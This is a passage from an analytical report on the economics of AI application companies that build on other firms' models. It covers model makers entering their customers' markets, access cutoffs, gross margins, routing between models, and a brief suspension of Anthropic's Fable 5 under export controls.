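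- They can change prices at any time, and cheaper models from other companies would undermine any agreement to keep prices high.
- Software that routes requests to different models makes switching easy.

Their second argument is historical. They examined six industries that needed enormous investment and found that the builders rarely kept much of the value they created. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies expanded capacity so fast that prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Sellers of business software, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, because copies cost them nothing and customers find it hard to leave.

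Narayanan and Kapur conclude that model makers will try to become more like software companies. Model makers already sell products such as ChatGPT, which has long earned OpenAI more than its API has. They also send engineers to redesign how customers work. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an early attempt at a "digital worker" that could join every team in a company. Such an agent would pick up so much unwritten knowledge that the company couldn't easily get rid of the agent.

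Narayanan and Kapur describe the switching costs that wrapper companies hope will keep their customers. An agent accumulates documents, memories and custom instructions, and its users learn how it behaves while losing practice at doing the task themselves. Customers may also sign long contracts or pay in advance, but Narayanan and Kapur doubt that contracts will keep them for long, because experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave.

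### How well the argument holds up

Customers don't regard all models as the same product. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo list the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. They use these prices to argue that open-weight models put a ceiling on what the leading companies can charge. But a customer who pays about 22 times as much must see some difference, so the ceiling is high. The Bertrand argument applies better to the few leading model makers, whose models are more alike.

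Recent margins don't suggest a price war either. Qiu's *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to above 70% in about six months. SemiAnalysis attributes such margins to a shortage of computing capacity. This fits Bertrand's reasoning, since a seller with no spare chips can't take a rival's customers by undercutting it. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end, while SemiAnalysis expects the high margins to last.

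High margins on inference also don't guarantee a profit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about $559 million on $10.9 billion of revenue, and losses again later in the year. In their view, a model maker has to put its earnings into the next training run or fall behind.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also disagree with Narayanan and Kapur about who will profit. They expect the profits to go to chip suppliers and to organisations that use the models. A tax authority, for example, could use a model to flag suspected fraud, but a cleverer model would add little because the authority must be able to justify every decision legally. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think model makers can't lock customers in, because customers keep their own data and can switch models by changing settings. Narayanan and Kapur reply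 that this assumes model makers will keep selling only models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that learning from use could give model makers a lasting advantage in some kinds of work, perhaps including coding.

Korinek and Vipra question the starting point of this argument. They see economies of scale that could leave fewer companies in the model market, and those left could charge more for tokens. The argument would also fail if one company pulled far ahead, for instance because its AI was speeding up its own research. Narayanan and Kapur call that highly implausible, which is probably their boldest assumption.

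*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, January 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about applications from a weaker premise, that model abilities were levelling off. That has not happened, but the argument works even if models keep improving, as long as rivals keep up with each other.

If profits do move to applications, the forecast that the application layer is temporary would be partly wrong, because model makers would be building applications that they expect to last. Independent sellers could disappear while their kind of product did well. The legal department, for example, would still pay for a checklist, connectors and a "Review" button, but might buy them from Anthropic.

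### Evidence from Amazon, Apple and Google

Companies that own a platform have competed with the businesses built on it for decades. Software developers call this "Sherlocking", a term that comes from Apple giving its Sherlock search tool the functions of Watson, an outside developer's app.

Amazon is both a shop and a marketplace for other sellers. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, collected data in June 2013 on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered there. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them itself, or 3%. It tended to pick products that sold well and had good reviews. It was less likely to pick products whose sellers had to answer many customer questions, and each extra answer a month lowered the odds by about 10%.

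Zhu and Liu matched each of these products with a similar one that Amazon hadn't started selling. The products that Amazon now sold had cheaper shipping and ranked higher in sales. Outside sellers were six percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them. The affected sellers also cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to other sellers. But Amazon was selling the identical product, which is harder to compete with than a model maker's rival version of a contract reviewer.

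Developers may react before the platform owner has done anything. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android flashlight apps, podcast apps and apps that restrict a phone to a single use, after Apple had released equivalents for the iPhone but before Google had released them for Android. Apple's releases were a credible sign that Google would enter, because Google had ended up in the same market in 84% of 31 earlier cases. Developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%, while updating their other apps more often. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%.

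Entry can even help the other firms. Google released its Photos app in May 2015, and *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) used difference-in-differences to compare photography apps with other Android apps for three months before and after the release. If, for example, the share of photography apps with a major update rose from 20% to 24%, while the share among other apps rose from 20% to 21%, this method would attribute the extra three percentage points to Google's entry.

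The published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which covers 6,620 apps, estimates that major updates became 9.6% more likely. Foerderer and colleagues attribute the increase to consumers paying more attention to photography apps in general, which brought other developers new users and suggestions. Larger developers with a wider range of apps benefited most.

Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, helps explain why such studies disagree. He examined 22 cases in which Apple entered a market in its own App Store between 2016 and 2021, using similar apps on Google's store for comparison. On average, Apple's entry reduced the number of new rival apps by about 22%, but had no detectable effect on how many existing apps left. He found no effect in many markets. Surviving developers often switched from free to paid apps, especially when Apple had built the feature into the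 phone's operating system. Apps that clearly differed from Apple's gained users, while the most similar apps did not.

Leyden's results, applied to wrappers, suggest that a model maker's entry would deter new start-ups more than it would close existing ones. Something similar happened to a Chinese start-up whose founder spoke to 祝 (2026) for *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("Users and revenue, but AI applications are not a good business"), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost. The start-up sold automated workflows and raised more than a million dollars in December 2025. A month later, general agents began to offer reusable skills. At its peak the product brought in hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, and 70% to 80% of customers renewed, but investors refused to fund another round because they thought skills would replace the product.

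The comparison with phones has limits, because an iPhone developer can't take its customers to another kind of phone, while a wrapper can usually change models without its customers noticing. This difference matters when the platform owner releases a competing product. Kapacinskaite (2024) found in *Competing with the platform* that after Apple released its Files app, developers who also worked on another platform repositioned themselves, while those who depended on Apple alone put more effort into the threatened product.

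### Jasper after ChatGPT

Jasper, which wrote marketing copy with OpenAI's models, is the usual example of a wrapper that a better model destroyed. According to *The AI Wrapper is Dead*, an essay by the venture capital firm NFX, Jasper raised $125 million in 2022 at a $1.5 billion valuation. ChatGPT came out that November and could write the same kind of copy for free. Within about a year, Jasper cut its 2023 revenue forecast by at least 30% and laid off staff, and both founders stepped down.

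OpenAI had given the public a cheap way to use a general model directly, without building a marketing product. Jasper was in trouble both because a better model could do the writing and because the model's owner was offering it to Jasper's customers.

Jasper survived, though. 祝 reports that it moved into marketing for large companies, while a competitor, Copy.ai, now connects sales processes with customer databases. Both moved towards integrating with a company's workflow, which a chat window does not do.

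A Chinese tool for writing academic papers fared worse. In 2023 it charged about 70 yuan for a paper that took a fraction of a yuan in computing costs to generate, and it earned around 10 million yuan that year. Growth stopped in 2024. By 2025 general assistants such as Kimi and DeepSeek could write long texts cheaply or for free, and the tool's income fell to a few hundred yuan a day and then to zero. Its customers were mostly students who needed only one paper, so they had not built up records or habits that would keep them using it.

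### Cursor and Claude Code

In February 2025, when Cursor ran largely on Anthropic's models, Anthropic released a preview of its own coding agent, Claude Code. About a year later, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

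The market has since become more concentrated. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reported in November that two companies took 70% of what businesses spent on coding, and that one of them was far ahead. These figures may not measure the same thing as the earlier ones. OpenAI has also become a much larger competitor. Its coding agent, Codex, had reached 20 million active users by August, according to TMTPost's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*.

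Claude Code seems to have won customers more through price than by having a much better harness. In Liu and Han's tests, simpler harnesses did about as well with the same Claude model. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, reported in July that companies were leaving Cursor after it raised its prices. Cursor had little choice but to raise them, because it had been losing money on the computation it resold.

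Constantin also found companies that bypassed both products by using open-source harnesses, in some cases cutting their bills by up to 97%. Better models threaten Claude Code too. If a free harness and a good model are enough, Anthropic can charge for tokens but not much for the application, and customers can send their next request to another company's model.

Cursor has responded partly by training its own models. It also seems to have moved closer to another model maker, xAI. By November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed xAI's Grok first in its menu of models and included a link to xAI's own bot among its products. The closer relationship may give Cursor a more dependable supplier, but it makes Cursor less neutral.

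### When the supplier cuts a product off

A model maker can hurt a rival without building a better product, by refusing to supply the model. Anthropic did this in 2025 to Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Brookings quotes Anthropic's chief science officer as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". At the time, Anthropic was also building up its own coding tool, Claude Code, for the same programmers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought Windsurf that July.

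In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had been using to test GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, whose staff were using Claude through Cursor. Both companies were training rival models, so these cases are less worrying for a company whose product reviews contracts.

Anthropic's terms go further than Google's and OpenAI's, which refer only to competing models. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", and Brookings points out that this could cover a coding, legal or financial application as soon as Anthropic sells one of its own. Anthropic hasn't used the clause against legal products, and it would lose revenue from their makers if it did. But it could still decide to, and a start-up can't easily plan around that.

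*AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, calls this power a "kill switch" and notes that a supplier could also use it partially. Slowing a rival's requests, for instance, would be harder to detect than cutting them off.

Losing a supplier matters less if others sell something as good. Brookings expected a coding company that lost Claude to switch to OpenAI or Google, whose models were then about as capable, or to a Chinese open-weight model. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now sell applications to businesses, so a start-up may be competing with all three. If it uses an open-weight model instead, nobody can cut off its access to the weights it has already downloaded.

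### What the share sell-off measured

The Anthropic plugins that set off the fall in software shares early in 2026 added professional tools to an agent that Anthropic already sold. They weren't a new model, so investors were reacting more to a supplier entering its customers' markets than to a leap in what AI could do.

Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell. Brookings thought the sell-off was probably an overreaction, since most law firms and banks would still want an outside company to check and maintain software for important work. Later events partly support this view, as Anthropic's legal product now connects to Thomson Reuters's databases and Harvey has kept growing. But investors were trying to price what Thomson Reuters and RELX will earn from lawyers in five years, and neither development shows that.

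Large customers can also work directly with model makers. NFX notes that the law firm Freshfields is building customised tools with Anthropic. A firm of that size might otherwise have bought a specialist product, and it may worry that a legal start-up will one day compete with it for clients.

The evidence of displacement is clearer in China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which all make models, began selling office agents in 2026. 祝 cites data showing that traffic to 17 such products roughly tripled between March and June, with two-thirds of the increase going to the three large companies. One investor counted dozens of start-ups in this market at the beginning of the year but found fewer than ten still trying by August, and some had become resellers of Tencent's product. These were general office agents, a type of product in which start-ups have the least to offer that large companies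 lack.

### What a model maker can do that a start-up can't

A model maker knows what its next model can do months before anyone else, so it can design a product for abilities that other companies can't yet test. It also sees which kinds of requests are growing. Amazon similarly watched outside sellers find out what people wanted to buy.

A start-up that has the idea first may gain only a few months. Wu Xiankun founded Kuse, a Chinese company whose AI works on a user's files. He told 祝 that Kuse organised its product around folders before OpenAI's Codex did, and offered an agent inside Slack before Claude Tag did. He thought the head start was too short for Kuse to build up enough users or habits.

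The model maker could extend its lead by keeping its strongest models for its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this may be in its interest. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects leading companies to let sales of raw model access decline to protect their higher-margin products. A contract reviewer would then run on last year's model while the model maker's rival agent ran on this year's, and skilled engineering could not give it the same S, the value of better performance.

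A model maker can undercut start-ups on price, but doing so can reduce its own profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that it spends 30 cents producing the tokens for a contract review and sells them to a start-up for a dollar. It could offer the whole review for 80 cents, less than the start-up pays for the tokens alone. But if it takes a customer from that start-up, it earns 50 cents on the review instead of 70 cents on the tokens. The low price makes sense only if the customer would otherwise have used another company's model, or is likely to stay and pay more later.

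The Bertrand argument also weakens this advantage. If competition pushes token prices down to cost, the start-up pays the same 30 cents as the model maker. A model maker can undercut its customers most easily when its margin on tokens is high, which is also when it least needs to sell anything else.

A large model maker can afford to give its product away for a long time. Tencent's WorkBuddy gives each free user credits with a list value of about 25 yuan a month. For a million users that is 25 million yuan a month, a small sum for Tencent but more than most start-ups could afford. Companies such as Microsoft and Google can also include AI in office software that customers already buy, so the AI seems to cost nothing extra.

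### Training a model on its own harness

A model maker can also train a model inside its own harness. It gives the model thousands of tasks in its coding agent and rewards the attempts that succeed. The model learns to use that agent's tools, including the exact format for making changes with its file editor. The same model may then make more mistakes with a start-up's file editor that uses a different format.

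Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Models without that training varied much less. GPT-5.4's poor results on CORE-Bench outside OpenAI's Codex would fit this pattern, although nobody has shown that such training is the cause.

The effect is much smaller for Claude. On 391 of Liu and Han's easier bug-repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's leads of about two points are only just outside the margin of error. Even so, going from 93.1% to 95.1% removes more than a quarter of the failures, which a customer might notice.

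An independent seller can narrow the gap by imitating the tools the model was trained to use, which some model makers publish. It can also get the same benefit as a model maker by training an open-weight model on its own harness, as Cursor did.

### Where model makers are weak

Many companies don't want to depend on a single AI supplier. According to *Contested Ground* (2025), a study by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, business customers tend to use several providers at once, probably because earlier changes of technology left them locked in. A contract-review tool that can use any company's model addresses this concern better than Claude Code or Codex does for a programming team. But a large customer can subscribe to two general agents instead.

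Rogers (2026), in *I worked with Steve Jobs at Apple*, argues that model makers can't redesign the work of every hospital, insurer and law firm in person. He worked on the first iPhone and saw Apple's updates put small companies out of business. When Apple and Google gave away basic file storage and password management, Dropbox and 1Password survived by moving on to tools for whole organisations. Rogers picked his examples with hindsight, and he invests in start-ups, but his argument fits the data on Amazon, which also avoided products that took a lot of work to sell.

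EvenUp, which sells AI to American personal injury lawyers, seems to have found a market of this kind. NFX says more than 2,000 firms use it, and in October 2025 investors valued it at over $2 billion. Accident claims involve medical records, insurers and local courts, and a model maker would have to learn all this to serve a fairly small group of customers.

Kuse spent a long time perfecting a way to read PDF files on a large digital canvas, partly because model makers were concentrating on chat. Wu later concluded that hardly anyone wanted to read PDFs that way. He now thinks founders who look for whatever model makers won't do tend to end up in markets with few customers.

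Some customers also distrust a supplier that might learn from their work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that corporate agreements usually forbid model makers from training on customers' data. Narayanan and Kapur agree that most companies are reluctant to allow such training, but warn that a model maker needs to persuade only one customer in each industry, perhaps with a discount. What the model learned from one insurer, for example, would then be available to that insurer's competitors.

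US competition law gives wrapper companies little help. Under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in 2026, would stop large platforms from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. Brookings didn't expect Congress to pass such a law soon. The EU's Digital Markets Act already restricts how the largest platforms may favour their own products.

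*AI Neutrality* and Brookings both recommend a narrower rule that would let model makers sell applications but require them to treat similar customers alike. Anthropic could still sell a legal product, but it couldn't slow down a rival's requests or withdraw a model from that rival alone. Leyden's results also count against a complete ban, since Apple's entry did no measurable harm in many of the markets he studied. A neutrality rule would be difficult to enforce, because an outsider would have to determine whether a slow answer came from a busy data centre or a decision to slow down one customer.

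## Prices, margins and the freedom to change models

A wrapper's seller has to earn more from its customers than it pays for their tokens, even if no model maker competes with it or slows down its requests. Gross margin measures this as the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the margin is negative, every new user adds to the loss, however popular the product is.

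### One lawyer's subscription

Suppose a lawyer pays $30 a month for the contract reviewer (all figures here are invented). A forty-page contract is 25,000 tokens, and each round of the loop adds 2,500, so five calls use 25,000 + 27,500 + 30,000 + 32,500 + 35,000 = 150,000 tokens. At $4 per million tokens, a review costs 60 cents. Twenty reviews a month cost $12, and hosting and support cost another $3, which leaves the seller $15, or 50% of the price.

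In general, the gross margin is

G = (P − n·t·q − h) / P

where P is the monthly price, n the number of reviews, t the tokens per review in millions, q the price per million tokens, and h the other direct costs. Here is what happens when one input changes and the rest stay the same:

| Change | Monthly token cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | 50% |
| Tokens cost half as much | $6 | 70% |
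| Each review takes ten calls instead of five | $29 | −7% |
| The lawyer does 60 reviews instead of 20 | $36 | −30% |
| A cheaper model costs a tenth as much per token | $1.20 | 86% |

Doubling the calls more than doubles the tokens, to 362,500 a review, because later calls resend more text. Model makers usually charge less for text they have just processed, so the cost would rise by less than the token count.

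Cheaper tokens don't guarantee a better margin, because sellers tend to use them to let agents work longer. If the token price halves and the number of calls doubles, the margin in this example falls from 50% to 42%. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects the cost of running models for one agent workflow to rise more than fivefold through 2028, even though model prices are falling. In the *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), the investment firm ICONIQ's survey of over 300 executives at software companies, one company had budgeted ten cents for each run of a workflow. The cost passed $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves.

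A flat price is risky because some customers use far more than others. A lawyer who put 200 old contracts through the product in one month would cost the seller $123 and pay $30. That $93 loss would use up the gross profit from six ordinary users. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, described this problem at Cursor, a coding company that then had around 150 employees. Cursor lost the most on individual developers who used huge amounts of computation on a subscription, and had far better margins on business customers, who paid partly by use.

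Sellers are moving towards charging by use. The share that did so rose from 35% to 42% between two ICONIQ surveys six months apart, and the share that charged for results rose from 18% to 23%. At $1.50 a review, the lawyer with 20 reviews still pays $30. A lawyer with 60 pays $90 instead of $30, which raises the seller's margin on that customer from −30% to 57%. But the higher bills give the heaviest users the strongest reason to compare the product with a general agent.

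### Reported margins

Kuse, the Chinese company whose AI works on a user's files, was gaining more than 10,000 users a day in early 2026. Its founder, Wu Xiankun, told 祝 that he tried to slow the growth. Each new user received trial credits worth several dollars, and even paying users were expensive to serve. After repeated price changes, Kuse's gross margin was barely above zero. Wu had seen rival office agents with margins of −40% and even −200%.

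Cursor had the same problem at a much larger scale. Its gross margin was −23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, or about −31% including the computing costs of free users, according to 祝's August article in LatePost. The −23% figure comes from The Information, whose column *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* added that the margin had recently turned positive. Sacra estimates that by April, four months before the LatePost article, Cursor was making a slight gross profit because it used its own model more and sent other requests to cheaper models.

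A company can also improve its gross margin by moving costs to another line of its accounts. The Information notes that some start-ups record part of their spending on models as marketing, which raises their gross margin but leaves their total loss unchanged. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave its gross margin for 2024 as about 60%. It had counted about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. 祝 reports that the margin would have been negative if Perplexity had counted that money as a cost of serving customers.

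祝 also contrasts an average margin of about 25% at fast-growing AI companies with about 70% at mature cloud software companies. The 25% comes from Bessemer Venture Partners' *State of AI 2025* (2025), which draws on data from the firm's portfolio companies, and applies only to a group that Bessemer calls "Supernovas". These companies average $40 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year and $125 million in their second. Bessemer's "Shooting Stars" grow more slowly, from about $3 million in the first year. Their gross margins are around 60%, according to Next Big Teng's *The State of AI 2025* (2025), a newsletter version of the same report. So low margins are associated with extreme growth more than with AI products in general, possibly because the fastest-growing companies give the most away.

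Margins also seem to be rising. Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026) reports that, by ICONIQ's figures, margins on applications alone rose from 33% in 2024 to 38% in 2025 and are projected to reach 45% in 2026. Executives supplied these numbers themselves, and they need investors to believe the 2026 forecast.

Figures from listed companies are more dependable because their accounts are audited. Fortune (2026) reported that the gross margin of Figma, which sells design software, fell from roughly 92% to 86% by the last quarter of 2025 because of the cost of running AI models at scale. Figma can afford this, but the same six-point drop would leave a wrapper that starts at 38% with 32%.

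### What the revenue figures leave out

Menlo Ventures' estimate of $19 billion in 2025 is still the usual figure for the whole AI application layer. The firm, which has a stake in Anthropic, also counted at least ten AI products with more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and 50 with more than $100 million. The model makers' own programming interfaces lead that list, so many of the largest products aren't wrappers.

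Estimates of AI revenue differ greatly because they cover different things. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compares Menlo's figure of $37 billion for generative AI at American companies with a Gartner forecast of $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. The annualised revenue that AI companies disclose totals $100 billion to $135 billion.

Sacra estimates that Cursor reached $4 billion in annualised revenue in May 2026, up from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. The May figure is more than ten times Harvey's for August. The 100 large companies that a16z surveyed spent nearly $6 million each on AI applications, more than the roughly $3.9 million they had expected. But a16z invests in OpenAI and in application companies, and it says its sample wasn't random.

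Annualised revenue, or run-rate, usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. According to one investor, some founders instead multiply their best day by 365, or treat annual fees collected in one month as if customers paid them every month. If a company sells 1,000 annual plans at $240 in its launch month, it collects $240,000. Multiplying that by twelve gives $2.88 million, although those customers owe nothing more until the next year.

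Annual recurring revenue, even when calculated honestly, assumes that customers stay. Suppose a wrapper earns $100,000 in a month and loses a tenth of its customers every month. If it gains no new customers, it will earn about $646,000 over the next year instead of $1.2 million. Kuse announced $9 million in annual recurring revenue after 60 days. Wu now says the company was really reselling tokens, and that calling this recurring revenue was like a shop calling its total sales recurring revenue.

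Most lists of successful AI companies also leave out failures. Bessemer's growth figures describe companies that an investor chose, and a payment company's study that 祝 cites covers the top 100 AI companies by revenue, all of which had found customers. a16z ranks the 50 most popular consumer AI products, and only 14 companies appeared on every list from 2023 to 2025. Some of the others may still make money, but a founder who studies only the current list will underestimate how often products drop off it.

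### Using whichever model is best

A wrapper company can reduce its token bill by choosing a model for each request, which engineers call routing. In the contract reviewer, it could work like this:

1. The code looks at the document's type and length, and whether the company has flagged the supplier as risky.
2. It sends routine contracts to a cheap model and risky ones directly to a strong model.
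3. Its usual checks on quotations and checklist items test the cheap model's review.
4. If a review fails, the code sends the contract to the strong model.

Suppose all 20 of the lawyer's contracts go to the cheap model first, at six cents each, and four fail and go to the strong model at 60 cents. Tokens then cost $3.60 a month instead of $12, and the gross margin rises from 50% to 78%. The weak point is step 3, because ordinary code can catch an invented quotation but not a plausible review that misses how one clause overrides another. The company would see the saving on its next bill, but such a mistake may not cause trouble for years.

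Routing also lets an independent wrapper benefit from a rival's progress. Harvey once trained its own legal model, but Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all beat it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test. Harvey dropped the model and began sending each kind of task to whichever outside model suited it. Better general models had made Harvey's own model worthless but improved its product. Sacra put Harvey's annual recurring revenue at $195 million, a little over half of what it reached by August 2026.

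A model maker's general agent normally runs only on that company's models. If Claude is best at drafting and Gemini at finding facts in long documents, a wrapper can use both. But other wrappers can do the same, so this freedom protects a seller more against Anthropic or Google than against another start-up.

Most companies now use several models. In a16z's survey, 81% of large companies were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) found that companies building AI products used about 3.1 model providers on average, up from 2.8 six months before. ICONIQ's next survey found about 3.3 models.

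Even so, they might find it hard to do without a particular supplier. Upstarts Media reported from the December survey that Google had passed Anthropic as builders' second choice, behind OpenAI. In ICONIQ's later survey, Anthropic was the most cited provider, and its share had risen from 51% to 81% in six months. Builders can evidently switch quickly, but they often switch to the same supplier.

### Cheaper models and what they give up

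Open-weight models give wrappers another way to cut costs. Messer (2026) argued in an October opinion piece, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, that the best open models had nearly matched the best closed ones in quality, while the price gap was still enormous. He advises companies to use dozens of specialised models, and he has an interest in the idea because he founded a company that sells AI.

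List prices confirm the price gap, with Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 differing about 22-fold. The quality gap depends on the task. In Ye's test on card payments, GPT-5.6 stayed 22 points ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard questions even when both could look up the definitions. But GLM-5.3-Flash is a small model, and GLM's flagship might have come closer.

Legal work is an example of what training can add. In *The Substitution Wave in AI*, Tunguz (2026) quotes Harvey's results on 100 tasks from its Legal Agent Benchmark, where an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open-weight models, worked on the same tasks and also tried an open model, GLM 5.1, that could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice on difficult parts.

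| System | Tasks passed out of 100 | Cost of the 100 tasks | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 with further training | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |

The difference between 14 and 15 is well within chance, so the trained model seems to have done about as well for a tenth of the price. Without the extra training, Kimi passed 11. All three systems still failed at least 82 tasks. Fireworks sells this kind of training. Harvey has since trained a model on the newer Kimi K3. It comes second on the full benchmark, which Harvey designed.

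Other companies have moved further. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, switched all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4, and its founder says the switch has saved millions of dollars and improved results on many core uses. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, sends suitable prompts to cheaper models, and in some cases its costs have stayed roughly flat while its token use has grown exponentially. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, concludes that buyers spend what they save on more tokens. If he is right, cheaper models will improve wrappers' products more than their margins.

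The control code, or harness, also affects this bill. In another post, Tunguz cites Berkeley data in which the right harness cut the cost of the same result by 71% with no loss of accuracy. Two start-ups charging the same price for that result could earn gross margins of 38% and 75%, depending on the harness.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic under export controls to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer, but its older models kept working.

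Wrappers that could change models coped easily. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding tool only three days earlier. It suspended the model and continued to offer Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Cosmic, a small company that sells software for managing website content, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that its agents moved to Opus 4.8 and stayed there until a customer switched them back.

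Some users turned to open-weight models. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3 became the third most popular model among people who used Kilo's coding tool through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Kilo warns that M3's own service runs in a Chinese lab, which raises questions about data, but customers can run the model on their own computers or choose another host.

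Access returned from 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). The episode was a mild test because hardly anyone had built a product around a model that was a few days old, and the next-best Claude was still available. Losing every Claude model would be much harder on the 81% of builders who use Anthropic, because a harness that suits one company's model can make another's perform badly. A seller that had never tested its product on a second supplier's model would have to do so while customers waited.

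The withdrawal also showed an advantage of independence. Anthropic's own agents lost Fable 5 too, and Anthropic could offer customers only its older models, while a wrapper could offer them the best model from OpenAI or Google.

### How long an advantage has to last

A temporary advantage can be worth paying for. Suppose the company that sells the contract reviewer spends $300,000 on a feature that no general agent has. The feature attracts 200 new users a month, each worth $15 a month in gross profit. It earns $3,000 in the first month, $6,000 in the second and so on, and covers its cost in month 14. At the Supernovas' 25% margin, each user brings in only $7.50 a month, and the feature takes 20 months to cover its cost. At the 78% margin that routing made possible, it takes 11 months.

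Now suppose a general agent offers the same feature after a year. New sales stop, and a tenth of the users leave every month. By the end of that year, the seller has earned $234,000 and has 2,400 users, whose payments cover the rest of the investment by month 15. If the general agent offers the feature after only six months, the seller has earned $63,000 and has 1,200 users, who bring in another $162,000 before the last of them leaves. The seller never recovers the remaining $75,000 of its investment.

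Losing a tenth of users a month isn't an unusually pessimistic assumption. At that rate, 28% remain after a year, and Poyar found that AI products under $50 a month kept 23% of their revenue. In this example, the feature can still earn back its cost after its lead ends, as long as the lead lasts long enough to attract users and enough of them stay.

Some real leads have lasted only months. Zhang Jiayuan launched Devv Search, which answered programmers' questions with sources, in November 2023, and it earned several hundred thousand dollars in six months. He told 祝 that he had expected to spend a year or two on search before moving on to tools that write code, but better models cut that to half a year. His team then spent about six months on a product that built apps from plain descriptions. It came out too late and won few users, and he later judged that the idea had been viable only from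 September to November 2024.

The Chinese tool for writing academic papers did better before its revenue fell to zero. Its founder says about half of its 2023 revenue, or roughly 5 million yuan, was net profit.

Owners can also earn their return by selling the company. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was about $500 million ahead of Cursor's, according to 鲍's *"AI编程新贵"Cursor来时路* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Yet in April SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and would have owed it $10 billion if it had declined. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the companies had signed a binding all-share deal. The owners' return therefore depends on SpaceX's share price. When the sale closed in August, Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger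 models that cost less to run.

The sale made Cursor less independent. According to another post by Tunguz, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models from 12 November, citing "experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic raised Cursor's allowance of Claude the same day. But without access to OpenAI's models, Cursor can't route its customers' requests to OpenAI's next coding model, even if it is the best.
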